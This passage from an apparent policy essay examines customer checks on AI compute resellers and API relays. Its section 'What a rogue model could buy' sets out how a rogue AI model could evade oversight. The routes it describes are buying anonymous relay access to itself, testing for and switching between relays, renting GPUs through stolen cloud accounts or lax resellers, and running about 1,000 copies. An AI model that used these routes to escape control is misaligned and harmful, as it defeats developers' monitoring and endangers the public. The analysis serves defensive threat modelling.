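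Banks have a similar problem when they handle payments for other banks. The Financial Action Task Force expects a bank to assess whether the other bank's own checks are adequate, not to identify every one of its customers, which would be impractical. A GPU seller could do the same with a reseller, but it would have less evidence to rely on, because resellers of computing power, unlike banks, usually aren't licensed or inspected.

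The duty to check customers gets weaker with every company in the chain. If each reseller has an 80% chance of checking its customers properly and passing the same duty on to the next, the chance that somebody has properly checked the final user is 80% with one reseller, 51% with three and 33% with five. These figures are too optimistic, because not all users pick resellers at random. Someone who wants to avoid a check will look for a reseller that doesn't make one, and the other resellers' checks won't stop them.

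Sellers further down the chain also have less reason to be careful. A reseller that signed a contract with Anthropic could lose its access if its customers misbehave. A person who buys from that reseller and sells on a shopping site has no contract with Anthropic and may live in a country whose courts would not enforce one. Each company can also say, often truthfully, that it didn't know who was further down the chain. With GPU rental, the owner of the chips normally can't read the work either, so if a reseller like Megaspeed doesn't check its customers well, nobody else can correct the failure.

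A seller can limit the damage by forbidding its resellers to supply other resellers, which keeps the chain short. It can also require every request to include a coded identifier for the final user. OpenAI's API already has a field for one, so that OpenAI can act against a single user without cutting off the entire business that serves them. This would help an honest reseller, but a dishonest one could invent the identifiers.

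Test purchases would help catch dishonest resellers. The seller could hire people to ask resellers for access without identification, then drop the resellers that agreed. Findley, Nielson and Sharman used a similar method when they asked thousands of agents to set up anonymous companies. The tests would also give resellers reason to fear that any customer might be a tester.

### What a rogue model could buy

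A rogue model without a copy of its own weights could buy access to itself from a relay. According to Okta, which makes log-in software, many sellers in this market don't ask for any personal information, and some offer customer support when an account stops working. The model would not need to find helpers with passports or manage hundreds of accounts, because the relay has already done both. Two of the argument's premises therefore look false for hosted models, because people who pass the checks do supply strangers and a buyer can add up many small amounts.

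If an AI agent sends one request every 30 seconds, day and night, Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day would support about 1,000 agents. A rogue model would have to pay for this access, but at relay prices it could buy up to ten times as much for the same money.

The model might still need a helper to pay, because many relays take Alipay or WeChat Pay, which verify their users' identities. One helper would be enough, however, and some relays accept dollars.

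The access would also be poor. A relay might secretly answer with a cheaper model, which would be a much bigger problem for a rogue model trying to run more copies of itself than for a programmer. The rogue model could test for this with questions like those Zhang and colleagues used, and switch relays if the answers were wrong. It would also have to switch whenever a relay closed, as four of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified had done by the time they published.

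The relay's operator can read every request and could sell the records, or blackmail or rob the customer. An operator that discovered a rogue model would probably not call the police, because that would draw attention to its own business. A relay hides the customer's identity, but the model's developer can normally still read the requests, so it can refuse dangerous ones and look for patterns that suggest a rogue model. This is probably the best remaining defence against a rogue model that depends on a hosted one. It is weakest for customers with zero data retention, which the life-science platform that Anthropic banned had used.

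A rogue model that has its own weights would get much less from this market, because it needs GPUs and relays sell the output of models that other companies run. It could use a stolen cloud account to rent GPUs, but most small accounts have little or no GPU quota, and a single eight-GPU server would add about $1,500 a day to the victim's bill. It would do better with a careless but legitimate GPU reseller that takes payment in advance and doesn't ask who the machines are for. There is far less evidence about how many such resellers exist, partly because GPU sellers have published nothing like Anthropic's two disclosures.
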